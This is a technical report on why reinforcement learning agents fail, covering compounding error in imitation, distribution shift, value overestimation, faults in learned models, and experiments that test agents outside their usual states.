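DAgger needs an expert to label whatever states the learner reaches, which is awkward if the expert is a person who must supply steering commands without feeling the car respond. The extra states can also be a problem for a small model. In *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2021) copied trained neural networks into decision trees so that people could read the rules. They point out that DAgger adds states the original network might never visit, which still affect the shape of the tree. They instead keep the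 original data and weight each wrong action by how much it reduces long-term reward, so that the tree gives priority to states where a mistake would be disastrous. They report higher returns than with plain cloning, but acknowledge that this weighting works on its own only when the tree is large. For smaller trees, they add back a penalty for disagreeing with the network.

Agents that learn online automatically get some of DAgger's protection, because their training data includes the results of their own mistakes. Offline agents lack this protection and also have trouble with actions missing from the dataset.

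### When compounding error is mild

Practitioners have often found that behavioural cloning works fine, which is hard to reconcile with a quadratic penalty. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited recordings in each.

In the easy regime, the architecture can represent the expert's policy exactly, so training can reduce $\epsilon$, and with it the $\epsilon T^2$ penalty, to zero. In the hard regime, the architecture cannot represent the expert's policy, and the clone's mistakes lead to states that the expert never visits. The quadratic penalty is then unavoidable in the worst case without further help from the expert.

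The middle regime, called "Goldilocks", also has an imperfect architecture, but the expert visits every state at least occasionally. If no state is more than $C$ times as common under the clone as under the expert, the extra cost is at most the smaller of $TCu\epsilon$ and $T^2\epsilon$. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.0001$, $u = 2$ and $C = 10$, the first bound is 0.2 and the second is 1. If the other values stay the same, the second bound is smaller once $C$ passes 50. Because the expert's recordings now cover all the relevant states, they can be reweighted towards the states the clone visits most, using a simulator to estimate the weights and no new labels.

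Spencer and his co-authors then cloned experts on seven standard control tasks, using 25 recorded episodes for each. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the expert scored 5,496 and the clone 5,349. On HalfCheetah, a running one, the clone scored slightly more than the expert. The clearest shortfall was on Ant, where the clone scored 3,353 and the expert 4,186, with a very wide spread between runs. They concluded that these benchmarks belong to the easy regime. They also repeated experiments in which other researchers had reported weak cloning, and got reasonable results with better optimisation and different models, so poor training had caused at least some of the error attributed to compounding. But cloning left the reweighting method almost nothing to improve on these benchmarks, so they could not show whether it works.

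*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) goes further and makes the case that the dependence on the length of the episode can disappear altogether, even with finite data. A simple version of the argument takes a list of $N$ deterministic policies, one of which is the expert's, and picks any policy that agrees with all $n$ recorded episodes. Consider a policy that would depart from the expert somewhere in more than a fraction $\delta$ of episodes. It survives all $n$ comparisons with probability at most $(1-\delta)^n \le e^{-\delta n}$. Adding this up over the list, we can be confident, except with probability $p$, that the chosen policy departs from the expert in at most a fraction

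$$\delta = \frac{\ln(N/p)}{n}$$

of episodes. With a million policies, 1,000 recordings and $p = 0.01$, that is 1.8%. $T$ does not appear in the formula. If the return for a whole episode lies between 0 and 1, the clone loses at most 0.018 on average, whether the episode has ten steps or ten thousand. If instead the agent can earn up to 1 at every step, the loss grows with $T$, but only linearly.

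This is consistent with the quadratic bound, which holds the error rate per step fixed while the episode gets longer. Here the number of recorded episodes is fixed, and longer episodes contain more labelled steps. The argument requires the expert's policy to be on the list, so it does not apply to a decision tree that is too small to copy its network. The list must also not grow too quickly with $T$, as it would if we trained a separate policy for each time step.

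### New start states and new levels

Even a policy that never makes a mistake can meet unfamiliar states if it starts somewhere new. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021) describe an agent in a grid of rooms that always starts in the top-left room and takes nearly the same path to the goal. If a tester starts it in the top-right room, they can't predict what it will do from recordings of its normal behaviour. Frost, Watkins and colleagues suggest using a second policy to move the agent to unusual places, then handing control back to the original policy. Because the agent gets there by legal moves, this method covers only reachable states and so excludes the sealed cell in the small maze.

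Even the first state of a new level is usually outside the support of the training distribution, although the level may be a new combination of familiar objects. The effect depends on how the network represents the change. Frost and colleagues consider removing one section of wall. If this barely changes the agent's internal representation, the agent will act as though the wall were still there. That does no harm if the old route is still open, although the agent may miss a shorter one.

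### Changed dynamics

Suppose the start cell of the small maze has a patch of ice, and the agent sometimes slides up when it tries to go right. Its learned action is still the best one in every cell of the route. The ice matters because it puts the agent in the left-hand corridor, where it faces the same problem as if it had started there. Frost and his co-authors treat such local changes as a cause of unfamiliar states. If the floor were icy everywhere, the agent's choices could be wrong even in familiar cells, as they are with reversed controls.

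Other agents are part of the dynamics too, and in competitive games an opponent can deliberately steer play into rare positions. In *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024) replace an agent's teammates during testing. Their simulators are deterministic and use fixed random seeds, so they can rerun the same episodes with the original teammates and attribute the difference in return to the replacement.

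### Changed observations

The world can also stay the same while the agent's view of it changes. Wibowo and colleagues treat a repainted scene as a new start state, because they count paint as part of the state, but they treat a moved camera as a change in the observation mechanism. They re-examined results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that learn from images, for two methods, PIE-G and SGQN, on tasks with a robotic hand. PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training, 60% after severe colour changes and 16% after a severe camera change. SGQN fell from about 89% in training to 32% after the colour changes and 51% after the camera change. The training figures are estimates read off published graphs, but PIE-G clearly did worse with the camera change and SGQN with the colour changes.

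Observations can also hide a change. In another of their examples, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3. Someone swaps the two probabilities and also mirrors the camera. The agent still observes "left" 70% of the time, so a monitor that only counts observations detects no change. Once the agent moves, its mirrored movements can reveal the change.

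### Changing one component at a time

Wibowo and his co-authors wrote the probability of one step of interaction as a product:

$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o\mid s)\,p(a\mid s,o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

Here $o$ is the observation and $s'$ the next state. Each factor corresponds to one of the five components in their taxonomy, with $p(s)$ standing for the start state at the beginning of an episode. They then changed the components separately in a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal, where the agent sees only a patch around itself:

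- The agent starts on the right-hand side instead of at the bottom.
- The patch shifts by one cell along both axes, with the edges wrapping around.
- The computer rounds the network's action scores before choosing an action.
- The obstacles move by one cell at every step.
- The rewards for moving, hitting an obstacle and reaching the goal change from −0.0001, −10 and +10 to −0.1, −1 and +1.

They tested three standard algorithms. DQN learns action values from a buffer of past experience, while A2C and PPO adjust the policy directly from fresh episodes. The change came after 250 episodes, and the agents kept learning for another 150. The score for each run was

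$$\mathrm{SAS} = \frac{\sqrt{Z_{final}\,Z_{end}}}{1+\frac{T_{rec}}{150}(1-\Delta_{rec})(1-Z_{end})}$$

$Z_{end}$ is the success rate at the end, and $Z_{final}$ is the average success rate after the change, adjusted towards the average before it. $T_{rec}$ is the number of episodes the agent took to recover to 90% success, and $\Delta_{rec}$ is the rise from its lowest point to the end. A score of 1 is perfect. The table shows the mean over five runs, with the change in average success rate in brackets.

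| What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start state | 0.449 (−0.41) | 0.716 (−0.09) | 0.569 (−0.14) |
| Observation | 0.530 (−0.52) | 0.578 (−0.26) | 0.733 (+0.02) |
| Rounded action scores | 0.756 (−0.09) | 0.736 (+0.01) | 0.777 (+0.07) |
| Dynamics | 0.837 (−0.15) | 0.446 (−0.23) | 0.386 (−0.28) |
| Reward | 0.657 (−0.21) | 0.605 (−0.19) | 0.544 (−0.06) |

By this score, moving obstacles hurt A2C and PPO most but DQN least. DQN did worst with the new start position. The ranking also depends on the measure. The shifted view caused the largest fall in average success for both DQN and A2C, but both recovered enough by the end that their lowest scores came from other changes.

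These numbers measure how well an agent relearns, not how well a fixed policy copes with unfamiliar states. When the rewards changed, DQN's average success fell from 96% to 75%. A fixed policy does not use rewards to choose its actions, so this drop must have come from the further learning.

The paper reports the immediate effect of each change separately, but the success rate is a moving average over 50 episodes, so one new episode can change it by at most 0.02. The largest drop, for DQN at its new start position, is exactly 0.02, so the first episode after the change must have failed in all five runs. This is suggestive, but it is based on only five episodes.

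The scores also reflect some learning failure. Just before the change, DQN succeeded in about 96% of episodes, A2C in 81% and PPO in 73%. PPO was still improving, and its average success rose even after its action scores were rounded. A low PPO score is therefore partly due to incomplete training. Results also varied widely between runs, and several of the differences between algorithms are small compared with that variation.

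## Why do some policies never learn the task?

An agent that is still improving when training stops, like the PPO agent in the grid experiment, may only need more time. Other agents level off far below the best achievable score, or collapse after a good start. This can happen because the agent never finds the reward, its value estimates are wrong, its observations leave out something it needs, or its network is too small or has lost the ability to keep learning. Each cause tends to produce signs in the training record, but different causes can produce similar signs, and one cause can lead to another.

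### When the agent never finds the reward

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy task called combination-lock. The lock is a row of states with two actions in each. The correct action moves the agent forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the end.

In a task with 30 states, an agent that acts at random reaches the goal on about one attempt in a billion. Until it does, every step earns the same −1, so the rewards don't distinguish better actions from worse ones. The training curve is flat from the beginning, and a bigger network would not help because the stored experience contains no successful episode to learn from.

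Some algorithms learn from rare rewards much better than others. *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) gives the example of TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, which does well with frequent rewards and fails with rare ones. TD3 can succeed with rare rewards when combined with hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a successful one to reach wherever the agent ended up.

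### Missing information, lost plasticity and small networks

Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows whether the goal is to the left or right of the junction at the far end, where the agent can no longer see the sign. A policy without memory has to guess, so its success rate rises to about 50% and stays there. The value estimate at the junction settles at the average of the two outcomes, while each return is either a success or a failure. A game of pure chance would produce the same pattern, so the plateau suggests missing information only if a policy with memory could do better.

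Networks can also lose some of their ability to learn during training, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The network improves more slowly even though it keeps receiving useful new data, and a fresh network trained on the same data overtakes it.

A network that is too small has large errors even on its own training data, and enlarging the network reduces them. An architecture can also have limits on what it can represent that extra size does not remove, such as a lack of memory.

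### How unseen actions corrupt value estimates

Many algorithms learn action values with an update of this form:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The right-hand side includes the network's estimate for the next state $s'$, a practice called bootstrapping. In offline learning, $s$, $a$, $r$ and $s'$ all come from the dataset, so the update only needs values for states in the dataset. But the maximum is taken over every action in $s'$, including actions that were never recorded there, and the network's estimates for those actions are guesses.

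Suppose a state has ten unseen actions, all with a true value of 0, and the errors in their estimates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Each estimate is right on average, but the update uses the highest of the ten. The chance that none of them is above zero is only 1 in 1,024, and the expected maximum is about 1.54. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the 1.54 figure from earlier work by Smith and Winkler.

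We should expect some overestimation whenever we choose the action with the highest of several noisy estimates. Let $i$ be the chosen action and $j$ the action that is truly best. Action $i$ has an estimate at least as high as $j$'s and a true value no higher than $j$'s. The overestimate for $i$ is therefore at least as large as the overestimate for $j$, which is zero on average if the estimates are unbiased.

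The last column of the table gives the probability that at least one unseen action has a higher estimated value than a recorded action whose true value is 1 and whose estimate is exact.

| Unseen actions | Expected highest estimate among them | Chance that one beats the recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 58% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 82% |

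With ten unseen actions, the policy chooses wrongly 82% of the time and loses 1 each time it does.

The update also passes the error backwards. In the case where the ten unseen actions are the only ones available, suppose a recorded action in an earlier state leads there without any reward. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its target averages $0.9 \times 1.54$, or about 1.39, although its true value is 0. If the earlier state also has a recorded action with a true value of 1, the policy will prefer the worthless one about three times in four. The earlier state is well covered, since the dataset contains both actions, but the policy has high regret there because of a guess about the later state.

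In this way, a distribution shift between the recorded actions and the actions that the update considers can cause a learning failure before anyone tests the policy. In a long chain of states with new errors of the same kind at each one, the overestimate would build up towards $1.54/(1-0.9)$, or 15.4. More passes over the same data can't correct the overestimate, because the data doesn't show what the unseen actions lead to.

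With ten actions, overestimation is greatest when all are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their original paper, give figures for three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. The average overestimate falls from 0.85 at $\Delta = 0$ to 0.54 at $\Delta = 1$ and 0.07 at $\Delta = 3$. In that last case, the best option has the highest estimate 98% of the time. Overestimation is therefore largest in states where the choice of action matters least, and there it does harm mainly through the values passed back to earlier states. A network's errors may also be positively correlated across actions, which makes the overestimate smaller than if they were independent.

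### Learning from another agent's experience

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated learning from data collection by training agents in pairs on 57 Atari games. The active agent played and learned as usual. The passive agent learned from the same batches in the same order, but never chose a move during training. Both used Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects for overestimation, and their networks differed only in their random starting weights.

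In this "tandem" set-up, the passive agents generally did much worse. On average across the games, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data after 100 million steps. In about 12 games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, increasingly so as training went on.

The active agent learned from the same data with the same architecture, so limited network capacity cannot explain the gap. Too little training cannot explain it either, because extra updates made the passive agents worse.

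The researchers then tested how much of the gap came from errors passing backwards. They gave the passive network the active network's targets, so both were fitting the same numbers. The passive network no longer overestimated values relative to the active one, but in all but the easiest games it still failed to learn effectively.

Another experiment removed bootstrapping altogether. The researchers copied a trained agent, let the original keep playing without further learning, and trained the copy to predict the returns the original got. The copy's predictions became accurate on the data, but its play collapsed when it chose the actions with the highest predicted values. This also happened when the copy started from fresh random weights, so the old weights were not the cause. In terms of the ten-action example, picking the highest of several poor guesses was enough to ruin the policy. Bootstrapping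 made the overestimates larger but was not necessary for the failure.

The guesses were poor because the active agent mostly took its preferred action and left few examples of the alternatives. When the active agent acted at random more often, the gap between the two agents' scores narrowed. Making the game repeat actions at random had no substantial effect. A larger store of past experience mostly delayed the passive agent's decline rather than preventing it.

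The gap between the passive and active agents shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%. The passive agent also matched the active one when it shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network and trained only that layer. This suggests that the way a deep network extends its estimates to rare actions is part of the problem. Ostrovski and colleagues also varied the width and depth of the networks, but the main text and the appendix describe opposite effects.

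The tandem result is hard to classify as either a learning failure or a shift failure. The passive agent did badly in the same game that produced its data, with no change to the rules or the screen, so its score looks like a learning failure. But the main cause was that the data covered alternative actions poorly, and Ostrovski and colleagues argue that small errors then carried the agent into states unlike those in its data. The passive agents also lacked the constraints that offline algorithms use to keep a policy close to the recorded actions, so these experiments mostly show what happens without such constraints.

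### Faults in a learned model

Value estimates can be wrong even when an agent can try any action. Model-based policy optimisation (MBPO) trains a network, called the model, to predict the next state and the reward, and uses its predictions as extra training data for soft actor-critic (SAC). SAC is a standard algorithm that trains a policy together with a value function called the critic. In the implementation that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil studied, 95% of the critic's training data came from the model.

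MBPO does well on the simulated robots in OpenAI Gym. However, an earlier study by the same researchers found that it did no better than an untrained policy on seven of 15 tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine. The seven tasks were standing, walking and running with a humanoid, walking and running with a four-legged robot, and standing and hopping with a one-legged robot. MBPO failed on the same tasks it was trained on, so a change of environment cannot explain the failures. SAC without MBPO's synthetic data did better on most of the suite.

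Some of the failing critics estimated values around minus 100 million. The correct values lie between 0 and 100, because rewards in the suite lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. Normalising the critic's layers removed the most extreme values, but the critics' estimates then often settled near zero and MBPO still did worse than SAC. The earlier study had also considered overestimation, lost plasticity and badly chosen settings, but addressing these had not solved the problem.

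In the forensic study, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil traced the failures to two faults in how MBPO trains its model. One was that the model learned to predict states and rewards together without putting them on a common scale, so errors in the state predictions outweighed errors in the reward predictions. On the humanoid standing task, the model predicted rewards near zero, although the real data contained much higher ones. The critic trained mostly on these predictions and learned to expect almost no reward from any action. The agent also explored less as a result, and so collected less varied real data.

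The other fault was that the model predicted the change in state instead of the next state itself. This often works well when states change slowly, but on the humanoid standing task it made the predictions much more uncertain.

The researchers repaired both faults by rescaling the states and rewards separately and predicting the next state directly. Rescaling alone raised scores modestly, while direct prediction alone left them close to random. With both changes, MBPO overtook SAC on all five humanoid and four-legged tasks and kept its strong results in Gym. Doubling the width of the model's layers raised some scores further, although the main text reports this gain for the four-legged robot and the appendix reports it for the humanoid. Capacity was at most a secondary problem, since MBPO beat SAC on all five tasks with the original width.

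The repaired MBPO still failed at the two tasks with the one-legged robot. The model could not predict the signal from a contact sensor well, as this signal jumps abruptly. Removing the sensor let the repaired MBPO match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

Barkley and Fridovich-Keil also tested two variants of MBPO that filter or reject synthetic data when the model is uncertain. Both failed on the humanoid standing task until they received the same repair. Such a filter would not have fixed the model, though an engineer who saw unreliable synthetic data might well have added one. The detailed diagnosis comes from this one task, and some plots of the model's errors show a single run. But the same repair worked on four other tasks, which is good evidence that the diagnosis is broadly right.

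### Failures that persist with a billion transitions

Collecting more data is a natural response when an offline agent fails. Park and colleagues tested how much this helps on four simulated robotics tasks: rearranging eight cubes, solving two button puzzles of different sizes, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. The datasets ranged from a million transitions, a standard size, to a billion.

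They also tried to rule out distribution shift as an explanation. They dropped test goals that might require generalisation beyond the data, and gave the agents exact state information instead of images. To check the data's coverage, they showed that data from the same collection script was enough for near-perfect performance on versions of the task with fewer objects.

None of the four standard methods tested solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all of them failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Scores often levelled off well below the maximum. Training one of the methods with networks up to 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, improved some scores but did not solve the cube task, and sometimes a larger network did worse.

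Park and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the number of steps a task takes. They tested this on the combination lock, using datasets that covered it uniformly, so the agent had no reward to search for and no missing actions to guess about. They compared ordinary DQN with a version that adds up $n = 64$ recorded rewards before using its own estimate:

$$r_t + r_{t+1} + \cdots + r_{t+n-1} + \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+n},a')$$

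On a lock with 4,096 states, a value needs about 4,096 ordinary updates to get from the end to the start, but only 64 of the longer ones. If each update added a bias of 0.01, then without discounting the error at the start would be about 41 with ordinary updates and 0.64 with the longer ones.

As the locks got longer, ordinary DQN's performance fell faster than the 64-step version's. Both fitted their own targets about equally well, but ordinary DQN's values were much further from the true ones, and its errors grew with distance from the goal. A low training loss is therefore poor evidence that the values are accurate. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little or not at all.

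Behaviour cloning has no value function but also failed on the cubes, so value errors can't be the whole explanation. Park and colleagues suggest that the best action becomes harder to learn when it depends on a distant goal. Splitting the policy into one part that picks a nearby subgoal and another that reaches it improved cloning significantly on some tasks. Longer updates also helped on many tasks. Their method, SHARSA, combines both ideas and was the only one to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all.

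These results are strong evidence that more data and bigger networks may not make an unsuitable algorithm work, but weaker evidence that distribution shift played no part. Good coverage of the arrangements of a few cubes does not guarantee good coverage with eight. If each cube can occupy one of 20 positions and no two share a position, two cubes have 380 arrangements and eight have about five billion, which is more than the number of transitions in the largest dataset. Park and colleagues cite earlier work that found poor generalisation can also limit offline agents.

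Shortening the horizon can cause a learning failure. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even in simple deterministic environments with unlimited data. Suppose two corridors give no reward for the first five steps, and only one leads to a goal at step ten. An algorithm that scores each choice by only the next five rewards will rate the corridors equally, no matter how often the dataset shows an agent reaching the goal.

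## What happens when trained agents are tested outside their training states?

A researcher can test for a shift failure directly by putting an agent that plays well into a state it doesn't normally reach and observing how it plays from there. In 2018, Witty and colleagues did this with the Atari game Amidar, using their division of states into on-policy, off-policy and unreachable.

In Amidar, the player moves around a grid of tracks and earns a reward the first time it crosses each of the 88 line segments. Five enemies move along the same grid, and touching one ends the episode. The game is deterministic and always starts the same way, so an agent that repeats its choices sees the same game.

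The researchers built their own version, Intervenidar, which closely mimics the original but lets an experimenter fill segments or move the player and the enemies. Their agents saw only the last four frames of the screen, in greyscale. They trained an advanced version of DQN for about 50 million actions, until its reward levelled off.

### Off-policy and unreachable starts

To create off-policy states without changing the game, the researchers had another player take the first 100 to 900 steps and then handed control to the agent under test. In some trials the other player was a trained agent chosen because its network or training differed. In others the opening came from one of 75 recordings of human play. The researchers also let the agent play its own opening and then forced it to take 10 or 20 random actions.

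To create unreachable states, they changed one thing before the game began. They added a line segment, filled one to four segments, removed one to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, or moved the player. This makes the cause of a failure easier to find than with a human opening, which changes the player's position, the enemies' positions and the filled segments all at once.

The agent's reward fell most when some segments were already filled or the player started elsewhere. In these games the agent mostly stood still and often died without crossing any segment. In one example, filling just one segment cut the reward by a factor of about ten.

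We can estimate how much of that loss was avoidable because the enemies follow a fixed timetable. If we replayed the agent's button presses from the ordinary game with one segment already filled, the player would take the same path, avoid the same enemies and miss at most one point, under the rules that Witty and colleagues describe. The agent could therefore have achieved nearly its usual score, so most of the drop was regret rather than the result of a harder game.

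### What the network's values and representation showed

The network overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states. In the ordinary game, its errors were small and roughly symmetric around zero. The overestimates were largest in the conditions where the agent earned the least reward, which Witty and colleagues took as a sign that choosing good actions and estimating values correctly are related.

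However, some of this correlation comes from how the error is calculated, which is the estimated value minus the return the agent gets. If a network predicted 50 in three conditions and got 50, 25 and 5, its errors would be 0, 25 and 45. The published comparison also divides each error by the reward, which would turn these into 0, 1 and 9. The overestimates show that the network failed to predict its own poor performance, but the correlation adds little to that.

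The researchers also compared the network's last-layer activations for test states and training states. The changed games with the worst scores tended to be furthest from the training data. A network could also fail in the opposite way, by representing a new state almost the same way as a familiar one, as in Frost and colleagues' missing-wall example. In Amidar, the changes altered the representation, but the value estimates stayed too high.

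### Agents trained on the changed games

A low score in a changed game could also mean that the game is hard for this network and algorithm to learn. To check, Witty and colleagues trained a separate agent on each kind of change. The table gives these agents' rewards as a percentage of the baseline, which is presumably the original agent's reward in the ordinary game.

| Change | Reward of an agent trained with the change |
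|---|---|
| One segment added | 94% |
| One enemy shifted along its path | 74% |
| One to four enemies removed | 14% |
| One to four segments already filled | 77% |
| Player starts elsewhere | 90% |

An agent trained on moved starts reached 90%, which is good evidence that the original agent's collapse there was a shift failure. The same architecture and algorithm can learn to play from other positions almost as well as from the usual one, so the collapse was not due to a lack of capacity. The evidence for filled segments is nearly as good, since an agent trained on them reached 77%.

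The agent trained on the version with missing enemies earned only 14% of the baseline, even though removing enemies should make the game easier and replaying the original agent's button presses would be at least as safe as before. Under the rules described, this looks like a learning failure in the comparison agent, but the explanation might be some feature of Amidar that Intervenidar reproduces and Witty and colleagues don't describe. Either way, 14% is a poor estimate of what is achievable. An evaluator who treated it as the maximum could conclude that an original agent that also scored 14% had coped perfectly.

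### Longer training, smaller networks and random starts

Witty and colleagues tested copies of the agent saved after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions, and found that longer training raised the reward in the ordinary game but slightly lowered it in the changed ones. They also found that some smaller networks did better in the changed games. Halving the fully connected layers helped most, and removing a convolutional layer helped particularly when the enemies had changed.

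Starting each training episode with 50 random actions had a much bigger effect. It nearly doubled the reward after human openings and in all the unreachable conditions, and the resulting agent beat the original in every condition. With a shifted enemy, it did almost as well as the agent trained on that change.

After 50 random actions, the player will usually be in an odd place with an unusual set of segments filled. These states are still reachable, so they don't include the test states, but they resemble the test states more than the states on the original agent's single route do. Cobbe and colleagues saw the same effect with large numbers of CoinRun levels, where training near the test states was enough for the agent to generalise.

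However, the agents with random starts did not consistently have more reusable networks. Witty and colleagues froze each agent's convolutional layers and retrained the rest for 25 million steps in a version of the game where the enemies moved by different rules. The agents that coped best with unfamiliar states did not reliably perform best after this retraining. The researchers contrast this with work on image recognition, where features that generalise well also tend to transfer well.

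The experiments cover one game and one family of algorithms. When the study appeared in *Applied AI Letters* in 2021, Witty and colleagues limited their conclusion about learned representations to DQNs.

### Taking over from another robot controller

Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023) later tested swapping agents mid-episode on a larger scale in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*. They trained ten agents for each combination of four simulated robots and four algorithms, 160 in total. Each agent then took over from every other agent that controlled the same robot.

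The researchers needed starting states from which success was possible, because a robot that is already falling may be impossible to save. They ran each agent 200 times, kept the best 100 runs and took five states from each. A test agent failed if the simulator ended the episode early, usually because the robot had fallen over. The table compares how often agents failed when continuing from their own states and when taking over from other agents trained by the same algorithm.

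| Robot | Algorithm | Own states | Other agents' states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Humanoid | PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | SAC | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | SAC | 0.4% | 32.6% |
| Hopper (one leg) | PPO | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| Ant (four legs) | PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |

The agents rarely failed from their own states, so the problem was not a learning failure in any ordinary sense. The other agents' states were also reachable and recoverable, since those agents continued from them successfully. Lan and colleagues observed that each humanoid agent balanced by holding its upper body in a particular posture. An agent that took over had to shift the robot from another agent's posture to its own without letting it fall.

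Unfamiliar states can be nearly harmless, as they were for the Ant robot. Lan and colleagues report that different agents' states barely overlapped on any of the robots, but Ant has four legs and is hard to knock over. This fits the theory of compounding error, since recovery is easy. The evidence for the lack of overlap is fairly weak because it comes from a two-dimensional plot made with t-SNE, a method that can exaggerate the gaps between clusters.

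The robots' value estimates behaved differently from those in Amidar. When SAC agents took over a humanoid from other SAC agents, their average value estimate was 103 in states where they went on to fail and 305 where they succeeded, compared with about 590 in their own states. In the successful cases, they earned about 5.5 points per step, almost the same as the 5.7 they earned in ordinary runs, so the estimate of 305 was much too low. A network's value estimates can therefore be too high or too low outside its usual states. The estimates for failures and successes varied widely and overlapped, which limits their use as a warning of failure.

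More varied starting states helped again. Lan and colleagues first trained SAC agents from states that other agents had produced. When the states came from 16 other agents, the humanoid's failure rate when taking over from SAC agents fell from 38% to 13%. When they came from only one, the rate rose to 56%, perhaps because the new agent overfitted to that agent's states.

Their other method restarted the agent from its own earlier states, choosing ones where it had once done well but its value estimate was now low. This reduced the failure rate to about 6% without training on any other agent's states. The result suggests that agents lose some of their skill in states they stop visiting. If so, a list of every state seen in training would overstate what the final policy can handle.

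### Habits that depend on the usual route

An agent may also fail off its usual route because the route makes some information seem unnecessary. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) demonstrates this in a maze where a green or purple signal at the start shows which of two goals to aim for. The agent sees the signal only once but can remember it.

Once the agent has learned to take an upper route after green and a lower route after purple, it no longer needs to remember the signal, because it can tell from its location which signal it saw. In the test, a patch of ice pushes the agent from one route to the other. An agent that relies on location alone then heads for the wrong goal and gets −1 instead of +1. Agents trained with PPO did much worse with the ice, even though an agent could also have switched routes in the original maze by walking across.

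Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. The agent's own behaviour makes its location correlated with the right goal's location in the training data, even though the first does not determine the second. Running the same policy for longer would only make the correlation look more reliable.

A later paper by one of the researchers suggests that the training signal affects how strongly these habits form. In the main example of Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, an agent must collect a key before opening a door, and it gets 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 without it. Suppose its network has come to ignore the key, and it arrives with the key 99% of the time. Let $p$ be the probability of one combination of full state and action among all those the network treats alike, $Q$ its value and $\tilde{Q}$ the average value of the others. The value the network assigns to the whole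 group is $V = pQ + (1-p)\tilde{Q}$, so

$$Q - V = (1-p)(Q - \tilde{Q})$$

The advantage is the difference $Q - V$. If the agent always takes the same action at the door, the advantage is 0.01 with the key and −0.99 without it. Training on advantages therefore gives the rare failure a large weight. Training on $Q$ directly would strongly reinforce the action each time it succeeded but would not discourage it when it failed.

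In three simple environments, Suau found that agents trained with $Q$ failed away from their usual routes, while agents trained with advantages still performed well. Using advantages only helps if the agent sometimes arrives without the key, because otherwise the data contain no failures to weight. PPO normally uses advantages, but the PPO agents in the icy maze failed anyway. Suau reports that batch size and advantage normalisation can also change what the network learns.

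A habit like this cannot explain how the agent in Amidar behaved, because its choices must have depended on how the segments looked. The enemies move on a fixed schedule, so an agent could in principle ignore the segments and time its moves by the enemies' positions. Such an agent would have lost at most four points when one to four segments were already filled, but this was one of the conditions where the real agent did worst.

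### Three suspects in offline learning

Offline agents are harder to diagnose because their ordinary performance is often poor. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, considered three possible causes. The value function may be inaccurate, policy extraction (the method that turns values into a policy) may make poor use of the values, or the policy may act well in the dataset's states but badly in the new states it reaches when it runs. In this report's terms, the first two can produce a learning failure, and the third is a shift failure.

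To separate value learning from policy extraction, the researchers used algorithms that finish training the value function before they train the policy, so they could vary the amount of data for each stage independently. For each task and algorithm, they recorded scores in a grid they call a data-scaling matrix, with more value data along one axis and more policy data along the other. If scores rise only with more policy data, either the value function is not limiting performance at that point or the extraction method cannot use a better one.

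The grids cover eight sets of tasks, three ways of learning values and three ways of extracting a policy, with eight runs per cell and 15,488 runs in all. The extraction methods were:

- AWR, which copies recorded actions but gives more weight to those with high estimated advantages.
- DDPG+BC, which adjusts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values while penalising it for straying from recorded behaviour.
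- SfBC, which samples several actions from a cloned policy and takes the one with the highest estimated value.

The table shows some of the scores, averaged over each grid. IQL and CRL are value-learning methods, and IQL avoids estimating the values of unrecorded actions during training.

| Task | Values from | AWR | DDPG+BC | SfBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking robot, exploratory data | IQL | 99 | 191 | 140 |
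| Running robot, exploratory data | IQL | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Four-legged robot, any goal in a maze | CRL | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Four-legged robot, one goal in a maze | IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Kitchen tasks with a robot arm | IQL | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Robot arm controlled from images | IQL | 23 | 20 | 14 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat AWR in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and value method. The extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method. The main exception was the one-goal maze, where IQL had some success but a simpler value-learning method scored zero with every kind of extraction, so value learning clearly limited performance.

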